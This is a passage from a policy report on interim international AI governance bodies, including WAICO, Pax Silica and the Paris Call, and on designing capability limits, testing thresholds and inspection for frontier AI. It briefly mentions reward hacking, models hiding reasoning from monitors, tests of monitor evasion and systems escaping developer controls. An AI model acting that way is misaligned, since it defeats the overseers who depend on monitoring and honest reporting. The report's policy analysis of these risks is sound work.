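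A later agreement has no draft text, and nearly everything about it is undecided, including who would vote, which tests developers would have to pass and who would pay. An early body could narrow any of these choices. It could also draw money away from a UN fund for AI that Guterres has proposed.

### The Council of Europe convention

One AI treaty already exists, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The text, published by the Council of the EU as *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, but can choose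 how. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

Sources disagree about whether anyone has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories and records that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (October 2026) says that none of the signatories has ratified it. The database is more convincing because it gives the date and reproduces the declarations the EU made that day. Magliveras also says that no eligible state has ratified it, which is literally true if the EU does not count as a state.

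The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member.

The declarations in the Dutch database show that the convention leaves much freedom in how to cover private companies. The EU will cover them through its own AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". A later treaty could accommodate all three approaches, so the convention's substance does little to limit what that treaty could contain.

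Membership is a more likely source of friction. Countries outside the Council of Europe that did not help negotiate the convention can join only by invitation, after it has entered into force. If its parties tried to turn it into the global agreement, most African and Asian countries would face a text they had no part in writing. The convention lets its parties keep applying earlier agreements in ways that respect its purpose, but this provision does not give a later UN treaty priority over the convention.

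### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries.

Guey and colleagues had assessed the plan the month before. They scored fifteen AI instruments and bodies, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO got one point out of five, the joint lowest score. The signed agreement supplies most of what was missing, on paper, though the budget is still to come.

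#### What the agreement provides

According to Magliveras, the agreement has four aims: making AI available to all, expanding cooperation, narrowing the gap between countries in access to AI, and dealing with AI's risks. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, which keeps it out of the talks on autonomous weapons. Its functions include training, joint research and a platform that matches members who need AI technology with members who can supply it. WAICO is also meant to align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

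Another of WAICO's functions is to promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". This is its closest equivalent to a link with a later agreement, but the phrase does not specify which side should change. Convergence could mean that WAICO adopts whatever the UN agrees, or that its members press the UN to accept rules they already follow. The promise also places no restrictions on WAICO. The Climate Investment Funds at least undertook to close once something else was in place, although their sunset clause failed.

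Any state can apply to join WAICO, and the agreement sets no criteria. But the Council, in which all members sit, must approve each application, and without criteria it can refuse one for any reason. The Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standard-setting.

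Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into classes. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these contributions, and they may not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" the organisation's purposes. These rules protect WAICO from its donors, but they do not limit any harm WAICO might do to the UN process.

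A member can withdraw from WAICO with at least a year's notice, but must still meet its existing obligations, such as unpaid contributions. Magliveras covers withdrawal and finance in detail but mentions neither a sunset clause nor a rule on handing WAICO's work to a successor. The agreement probably has neither, as is usual for permanent organisations.

#### How many votes decide

WAICO's Council decides by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, and the quorum is two-thirds of all members.

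Two-thirds of 29 members is 19.3, so the quorum is 20. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision needs 14 votes if all 20 take part. Magliveras gives 13, which falls just short of two-thirds.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

In a large Council, slightly under half of the members can take a decision if attendance is poor. That share can fall further if "present and voting" excludes abstentions, as it usually does.

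The first row matters because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that a single member's vote could then pass a decision, but with two members present, this could happen only if the other abstained, since one vote is only half.

His broader concern is justified. The Council still has to write its rules of procedure and financial regulations and set the scale of contributions. If three states ratify well before the others, any two of them could decide all of this over the third's objections. States that ratified later would join an organisation whose rules they had not helped to write. Early clubs can prejudice a treaty in this way, but here the harm would fall on WAICO's own signatories. They could avoid it by ratifying quickly or by insisting that the first rules lapse once, say, 20 states have joined.

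#### Growth and entry into force

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam joined the signatories on 31 July, soon after the ceremony. SESEC later listed 37 members and cited a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's land and people. By 9 November there were 38, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

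The same spokesperson said China was the first country to ratify. Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026) reported that Russia's government had accepted the agreement in a decree published on 18 November and that the Russian foreign ministry was to notify China.

Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says the agreement enters into force on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. China and Russia have ratified the agreement, and there does not seem to be a public record of a third ratification. WAICO therefore probably did not yet legally exist as of early December.

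Its members have met despite this. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a "first summit" in Beijing at which Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. An Iranian official there also criticised technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", and called for fair access to computing power and AI models. Until the agreement is in force, signatories can discuss such ideas but cannot adopt them as decisions of the Council.

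#### China's case and Guterres's welcome

China presents WAICO as a way to help developing countries that have little access to AI and little say over its rules. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The need is real, since many countries take no part in discussions of AI governance. Officials who have been trained in AI and have used it would be better able to negotiate a treaty.

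Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative China announced in 2023, according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, a report by Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC. In the same speech he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He welcomed WAICO but did not give it a role in the UN process. Its 38 states are only about a fifth of the UN's members, so WAICO does not yet give every nation the seat at the table that Guterres asked for.

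#### The critics' case

Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. He expects that if WAICO produced binding principles, the UN could hardly keep it out of the Dialogue. He also suggests that WAICO's work would become a cornerstone of any legal instrument the scientific panel had to draft. The second worry is less plausible, since the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. But a group of governments in the Dialogue could easily use WAICO's rules as a first draft.

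SESEC asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to genuine pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. Members could adopt these standards without anyone imposing them. A member could get training and computing services through the matching platform, mostly from Chinese suppliers, since few other members have much to sell. Its officials would learn the suppliers' test methods, and its ministries would write them into contracts and then into regulations. If treaty talks began in 2030, dozens of states might support those methods simply because replacing them would be expensive.

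This is still a prediction, because WAICO has not begun to operate. The platform's contracts will provide the first evidence. If they require particular technical standards or make it hard to change suppliers, the critics will have a strong case. If members can buy from anyone and test models as they like, WAICO will look more like the aid programme China describes.

Membership gives some early evidence of division. Of WAICO's first 37 members, only Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe convention. Guey and colleagues scored founding texts on a scale where positive numbers mean more emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and negative numbers mean more emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the convention −1.5, and the UN's panel and Dialogue, scored together, zero. These scores measure how the bodies describe themselves, and WAICO's predates its agreement. Still,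 a UN treaty would have to attract states from both groups, which will be harder if each has grown used to its own rules.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of allies, with a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the early members, and India joined in February 2026. None of these countries is on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

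The United States argues that a few suppliers, many of them in China, could cut off materials that the whole industry depends on. Waiting for a universal agreement would not help, since China would be a party to it. A club is reasonable here by the tests for acting outside a negotiation, because its members can reduce their dependence without anyone else's consent.

Pax Silica could affect a later treaty without writing any AI rules. Advanced chips are one of the few things that states could count and control if they agreed to limit frontier AI. A group that includes major makers of chips and chipmaking materials would have a lot of bargaining power in treaty talks. Its members would also have a better fallback if talks failed, because their supplies would already be secure.

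That advantage could also help a treaty. States that already coordinate on chips could more easily verify limits on chips, and access to chips would give other states a strong reason to join. But this depends on whether the members would let a wider body use what they have built, and the declaration has no known provision for that.

Pax Silica also has a fund. If it pays for mines, factories and similar projects, it will compete mainly with industrial and security budgets and take little from a UN fund for training and computing in poor countries. The fund's larger effect would be to create vested interests, because companies that build plants relying on the initiative will want governments to continue it.

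### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

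An accord between one government and companies can shape what states agree later, even though it is not a parallel institution. By the time the Global Dialogue meets in May, the companies will have had three months to work with the American standards, and auditors will have begun to build a business on them. If a treaty later requires audits of frontier AI developers, the companies will ask negotiators to accept the audits they already have.

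Supporters answer that somebody has to start, and that the companies building the most capable models are mostly American. They are right about the starting point. A treaty on audits would be better if its drafters could first learn from a year or two of real audits, much as the Prototype Carbon Fund helped the drafters of the Clean Development Mechanism. Whether other states can learn from the audits depends on what the companies and the White House publish.

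The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has more countries but commits them to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

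Such a loose text can hardly limit what governments do later. One that signed the call could still seek strict testing in a treaty without retracting anything. The alerts are the part most worth keeping. If the signatories do share them, they will learn which incidents deserve a warning and how quickly companies can send one. Both lessons could help in drafting a treaty.

These commitments risk becoming a reason for governments not to negotiate. OpenAI and Anthropic are in both arrangements, so a minister who wants to avoid a treaty can already point out that leading companies have accepted outside checks. That argument would be easier to answer if the commitments expired on a fixed date, because the companies would then have to renew them in public or explain why not.

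### Money for AI in poorer countries

The idea of a UN fund for AI comes from Guterres's AI advisory body, which recommended one in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The fund would help developing countries get the skills, data and computing power they lack. UN members took up the proposal in the Global Digital Compact that September, but asked only for options for voluntary financing. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for the fund to be created and set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue.

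That figure was a target, not a total of pledges. At the same summit, an American official repeated that the United States rejects global governance of AI. That objection hardly applies to a fund that buys computing time for universities, since it would govern very little. But contributions are voluntary, so a government that dislikes the fund can decline to pay.

Other funders had already started. Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI, began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with commitments of $400 million. The French government, several foundations and companies including Google backed it, and it hoped to reach $2.5 billion within five years. In November 2023, Britain had announced £80 million for AI in international development, mainly in Africa, with partners including Canada, the Gates Foundation and the American aid agency USAID.

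All of these sums are announcements, which are a poor guide to how much money is paid. Governments had paid 79 per cent of their pledges to the Green Climate Fund by the end of 2025, and at that rate Current AI would receive about $320 million of its $400 million. The British programme is unlikely to receive any money that USAID had not yet paid when it closed.

The possible diversion from the UN fund is small so far. If Current AI's backers had paid the whole $400 million to the UN instead, it would have covered 13 per cent of the $3 billion:

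largest possible share = 400 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.13

The true share must be lower, because Current AI made its launch commitments a year before Guterres set his target, and many foundations and companies would not have given the money to a UN fund. If Current AI reached its own target of $2.5 billion, the largest possible share would rise to 83 per cent, and it would become important to know who would otherwise have paid the UN.

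WAICO may be the closer competitor. It offers the same kind of help to many of the same countries, and it can accept money from outside governments and companies. A donor with $50 million for AI training in Africa could give it to either. Developing countries might not object, since most care more about getting the training than about who provides it. But if the money went to WAICO, those that belong to the UN and not to WAICO would lose a vote.

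### A treaty nobody is negotiating

The main objection is that these bodies cannot prejudice a treaty nobody is negotiating. Its factual premise is sound. Magliveras finds no discussion of an AI treaty at the UN, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes efforts towards an agreement as still at a very early stage. It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they favoured slower development but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible.

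The objection is right about some kinds of prejudice. Nobody can show that a club has made its members less willing to compromise if they have never made an offer, or that money has been diverted from a fund that does not exist. Any claim today that WAICO or Pax Silica has damaged an AI treaty is therefore a guess.

Rules, rights and habits build up even when no one is negotiating. The plant breeders' form of protection, for example, was already law when trade negotiators took up the subject, and for decades there had been no negotiation for the breeders to prejudice. Such matters may even be easiest to settle when there are no negotiations, because the states that will care later are not yet paying attention.

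Talks could also start quickly. The General Assembly can open a negotiation by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Guterres has asked for a framework by November 2027. A serious AI accident could lead governments to negotiate sooner. They would then work with whatever tests, standards and institutions already existed.

Supporters of the early bodies can fairly reply that the treaty may never come, and that countries need training and safety checks now. That is a good reason not to delay the bodies, but it doesn't justify leaving out the clauses that would let them give way to the treaty. Those clauses would do almost no harm if the treaty never came, and they are easier to agree on before anyone has staff, contracts or market share to defend.

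### The bodies compared

The table applies the same questions to each arrangement. "None known" means that no such provision is publicly known.

| Body | Overlap with a later AI treaty | Money | Link to the UN track | End date and transition rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Large on rights, small on frontier AI | No fund | No priority for a later UN treaty | No end date; parties can leave |
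| WAICO | Large on training and standards | Members' dues, outside gifts and project income | Promises "convergence"; the UN could become an observer | None known; members can leave on a year's notice |
| Pax Silica | Small on rules, large on chips | Its own fund | None known | None known |
| White House Accord | Large on audits of developers | Companies presumably pay for their own audits | None known | Deadlines for companies, but no known end date |
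| Paris Call | Moderate on testing and incident alerts | No known fund | None known | None known |
| Current AI | Small on rules, large on the proposed UN fund's work | $400 million committed at launch | None known | None known |

WAICO has the most potential to prejudice a later agreement, and the Paris Call matters least. WAICO has a permanent staff and its own income, works on standards, and already has 38 members. Pax Silica could matter more if states ever negotiate limits on frontier AI, but it would affect their bargaining power more than the text of any agreement.

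Several texts that would reduce these risks have not yet been written. WAICO's Council can use its rules of procedure to invite the UN to observe every meeting, including closed ones, and to forbid members from citing WAICO's standards as precedents in UN talks. Its financial regulations can require supplier contracts to let members change their test methods. A few signatories, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, could ask for these terms before they ratify, while China still wants them as members.

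The drafters in Washington can publish the January standards in full and set a date for revising them. Contributors to Current AI can reserve the right, in their next agreements, to redirect unspent money to a UN fund if one opens.

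## Designing interim arrangements for frontier AI safety

An agreement on frontier AI would probably have to provide for testing models, sharing incident reports, limiting capability or computing power, and verifying that members comply. The twelve governments have planned a fund for testing. A club could start on any of these four tasks before wider talks open, but a later agreement could change some of its choices much more easily than others.

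### What an early club would fix in place

A club that tests models has to choose tasks and a pass mark. If the club keeps each model's full answers, a later body can replace both fairly easily and rescore the old answers by its own standard. If the club keeps only "pass" or "fail", the later body cannot compare new models with old ones.

Of the interim arrangements, incident sharing places the fewest lasting constraints on later ones. The participants decide what counts as an incident and who receives reports, but adding a recipient later is easy, and old reports stay useful if the definition changes.

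Members can change the number set as a limit at a meeting, but the unit it is measured in is harder to change because developers plan their training around it and auditors learn to check it. If the limit applies to computing power, the club may also affect who gets chips, and a treaty cannot easily move existing data centres.

Verification depends on inspectors whom companies trust with their secrets. A later treaty can appoint new inspectors, whom companies may resist, but it cannot recover secrets that earlier inspectors have passed on.

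| Function | What the club fixes | How easily a later agreement could change it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tasks and pass marks | Fairly easily, if full results survive | Keeping every model's answers |
| Incident sharing | Definitions and recipients | Easily | Letting any state join |
| Limiting capability | A unit and a first limit | The limit easily, the unit with difficulty | Tracking at least two measures from the start |
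| Limiting computing power | Who holds chips and data centres | With great difficulty | Supply contracts that require buyers to accept later inspections |
| Verifying compliance | Inspectors and their access to secrets | With some difficulty | Approvals that expire and access that a successor can inherit |

### The network of safety institutes

Government AI safety institutes already have an early testing club, the international network they set up in November 2024 (CADE, *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*). UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

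*The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the members' mission statement published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists research and testing among four priorities. The members "intend" and "plan" to work on these "in line with our mandates", so none of them is obliged to. In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Two governments could therefore test the same model in good faith and disagree about it, which is a good reason to work on common methods.

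In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by Britain. The UK government says the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name implies a weaker commitment, since a body can measure a danger without acting on it. But the network may now be more likely to shape a treaty. CADE describes an emphasis on "rigorous, comparable" ways of evaluating AI, and treaty negotiators would want comparable methods they could adopt.

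Most of those negotiators would come from countries that did not help develop the methods. China and India are not members of the network, nor is any Latin American country, and Kenya is the only African member. Kenya has also signed the WAICO agreement, so its officials may learn both sets of methods. The network has no known formal link to the UN's AI panel or Dialogue.

So far this does little harm, because the network does not license laboratories or decide which models may go on sale. That would change if members began to require tests that only their own institutes could run. In the meantime, members could publish their test methods in full and let institutes from other countries take part in the joint exercises without becoming members.

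### A limit based on predicting text

Companies may choose the measure used to set limits on AI before governments do. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers agree on common limits based on how well their models predict text and on other measurements.

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. This stage is pretraining. To measure the result, developers show the model text they held back and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

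loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity", the figure OpenAI reports, is the loss. A lower number means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the right token (e^−0.99). A later model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50 per cent, but does not know what they will be.

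Under the proposal, developers would set a first limit and agree on what they must achieve before they pass it. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September for safety work, though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards.

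#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results in tasks such as solving problems or writing code.

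According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan made the point with OpenAI's own models. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

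A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The measure is also easy to game, as Kaplan argues in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and get the rest of the capability from reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that this would be less safe, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. A developer might also relabel some of its pretraining as another stage, because new methods can blur the line between stages, as OpenAI admits.

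The two companies disagree less than these objections suggest. Pachocki had already listed the measure's failure to capture reasoning as one of its weaknesses, and Altman and Brockman want to use the measure alongside other evaluations. Kaplan's figures show that a limit based on loss alone would not work, but OpenAI did not quite propose one. Kaplan also accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which is a large part of why OpenAI wants to monitor pretraining.

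Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and external auditors based at the companies. Gaming all of these at once would be harder. But a company can game a capability score too, for instance by testing a weaker version of its model, and Anthropic itself calculates the score in Kaplan's comparison.

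#### From company chart to treaty

Governments have adopted neither measure, but perplexity could end up in a treaty without anyone formally choosing it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post in which Altman suggests that discussing perplexity could help with the standards that companies promised under the White House Accord. If those standards include perplexity, the companies' auditors will learn to check it, and regulators may then refer to it because auditors know it. By 2030, treaty negotiators would have several years of records for perplexity and none for other measures, so they would probably debate which value to set without reconsidering the measure itself.

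States without leading AI companies would be at a disadvantage in that argument. OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict its own internal code, which outsiders cannot see. Each company also uses different text and splits it into tokens differently, so a loss of 0.80 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.80 at another. Measuring loss per character would correct for the different tokens, but standardizing the text would be harder because a neutral body would have to keep a common sample secret from every developer and replace it often.

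Equal reductions in loss also do not mean equal gains in capability. Text is never fully predictable, so every model's loss must stay above some minimum, and nobody knows what that minimum is. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 would close a sixth of the remaining gap, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would close half. A treaty that lowered its loss limit by the same amount each time would therefore allow larger and larger gains in capability.

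An early agreement among companies can leave open how to measure general capability. The main text could refer to "general capability", and an annex could list the methods for measuring it, including at least one used before reinforcement learning and one used after. Each method would lapse after a year unless the members readopted it. Later negotiators would then have records from more than one method.

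Other proposals would limit the inputs to AI development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They expect companies to relabel their work to avoid the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest version would count everything a company does, but they exclude some activities so that companies can use the rest of their computing power for safety. Companies would then have an interest in defending each exclusion when a treaty was written.

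### Inspectors and company secrets

All of these limits depend on someone checking them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access when it studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

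The reason for hiding the evidence is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a government that reads the published version has to trust METR's choice among them as well as its honesty.

A small club can accept findings from inspectors who cannot show their evidence, if its members all trust those inspectors. A treaty between the United States and China could not simply adopt the club's list. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept such findings from American inspectors, and American companies would be unlikely to open their records to Chinese inspectors. The treaty would need joint teams, or checks that reveal less, such as counting chips.

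METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. An interim body should require its inspectors to do both. It should also write its access contracts so that a successor with equally strict confidentiality can take them over. Each inspector's approval should expire after two or three years.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

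Inspectors also need to know which models to inspect, and the answer changes quickly. Researchers at METR measure a model's time horizon, the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued:

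growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

The horizon would grow about threefold in six months, tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three years. Public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. After three years of such growth, they would manage tasks of up to about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

Plans should allow for error in that figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested variations of METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in each. Even with an error that small, growth over three years could be anywhere from about 550-fold to 2,200-fold. The horizons are less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, this would move the date when models cross a given threshold by about four months.

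A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice, and that the length of those tasks is growing much more slowly than the trend implies. This matters more for predicting AI's effects on research or jobs than for drafting thresholds. If the doubling time were twice as long, task length would still grow 32-fold over three years, and a threshold set at the start would still be useless by the end.

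A testing threshold can cover too many models or too few. If a club decides to test every model with a time horizon above 30 hours, within a year or two it may have to test dozens of ordinary products, leaving its inspectors less time for the dangerous ones. A threshold in computing power misses capable models because developers learn to train them with less computation. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Faisal. California's law on frontier AI uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model and so would seem to miss most of them, although the company remains covered if any of its models exceeds that threshold.

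The institution can last for years if its thresholds are revised often. Suppose members will accept a threshold that is out of date by a factor of four. A threshold becomes that outdated after two doublings, or 7.2 months. If members need three months to agree on each revision, they have to start the next one about four months after finishing the last. Parliaments cannot ratify amendments that quickly, so the thresholds belong in an annex that a technical committee can change. The committee also needs a default for when a revision is late. For testing, the old threshold should stay in force until members agree on a new one, because too many tests do less harm than none.

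### Models that already exist

The most ambitious proposal for a treaty to stop further AI progress comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of AI training runs. The agreement would also ban research that moves towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties would not trust one another. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. A treaty of this kind would also have to deal with the models that already exist.

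The restrictions would last "until AI development can proceed without these risks". This condition is at least as open to dispute as the "effective" financial architecture in the climate funds' clause. A developer with a promising safety method would say the condition had been met, and its rivals would disagree. Negotiators who took up the idea would have to decide who judges whether it has been met and what happens in the meantime. They would also have to require a state that leaves to accept inspections throughout its notice period, because it would be preparing to train new models then.

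Scher and colleagues would preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", exempting existing applications from new restrictions only if they are safe. Hospitals and businesses depend on existing models, and governments whose companies own the best ones would be more likely to join if those companies could keep earning from them. But someone would have to decide which current applications are safe.

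Grandfathering by date alone would be a mistake. If the treaty exempted every model trained before it entered into force, and states took 18 months to ratify it, the time horizon of AI models could grow 32-fold during ratification, assuming it doubled every 3.6 months. Developers would also rush to finish their largest models, unless the cut-off date had already passed when states announced the talks. Even then, the companies that moved first would have the strongest legal models, possibly for years, and states that joined later might object to this advantage.

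The treaty can reduce both problems by protecting the use of an existing model but not its further development. A company could keep serving customers with the model if the model passed the treaty's tests within a year and the company reported incidents. The company would need permission to train the model further or use it to build a successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a milder restriction, according to Faisal. Under it, developers would wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced internal models for AI research.

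An interim treaty has to cover unreleased models. Faisal notes that the lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve is a system the company uses internally, which a treaty that listed only released products would miss. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone may have a copy. A treaty can regulate companies that run these models for others, but it cannot recall the copies, so testing the models mostly helps people prepare for the risks.

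### Ending the body without ending the safeguard

A sunset clause is riskier for a capability limit than for some other functions, because every developer has a reason to prepare a large training run for the known date when the limit expires. It is better to keep the last limit in force while the club loses its power to change it or grant exceptions. Members would find the old limit increasingly inconvenient, which would give them a reason to negotiate a successor but also a reason to leave. A frozen limit may therefore last only as long as members expect the talks to succeed.

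Testing can stop more safely, provided the club finishes tests already under way and keeps the results. Warnings should continue whatever happens to the committee that runs the alerts, because a government about to install a system needs to know whether that system escaped its developer's controls last week.

### A small club or wide membership

#### The case for starting small

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and each of them can slow down more easily if the others do too. An agreement among them could take months, while a treaty open to every state usually takes years. At the current pace, models' time horizon (the length of tasks they can complete) would grow tenfold during even one year of waiting.

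If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, which weakens the usual objection that China would catch up while the members held back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They learn from American models' outputs, copy methods that others have shown to work, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. On this argument, the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China, and a club that began with the United States would cover most of the immediate danger.

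#### The case for including everyone

A small club can hold back only while it is ahead of its rivals. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. A club that waits until it feels far enough ahead may therefore never impose its limit.

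OpenAI expects models developed around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. Within a few years, countries that have no such models now will have companies that build or run them. If the club has already chosen the measure, the inspectors and the first limit by then, these countries' governments will be asked to obey rules they never discussed, and some will refuse.

Even leading companies see a need for broader arrangements. The Decoder reports that *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

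Whether an interim arrangement should start with a few countries or many depends on its function. A small club is a reasonable way to start limiting AI capability, because waiting for every country to join means having no limit. But the club needs China to join within a year or so, and it should involve Chinese experts in choosing how to measure capability before it has years of records in one unit. Testing can also start with a few members if outsiders can see and repeat the tests. There is hardly any reason to restrict incident sharing to a closed club, because each new member can report incidents that the others would otherwise miss, and members give up little by warning one more government.

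### An interim body for sharing incidents

The signatories of the Paris Call have promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but a promise among six countries and ten companies is not yet a system. If the twelve governments wanted to build one in 2027, they could begin with this charter:

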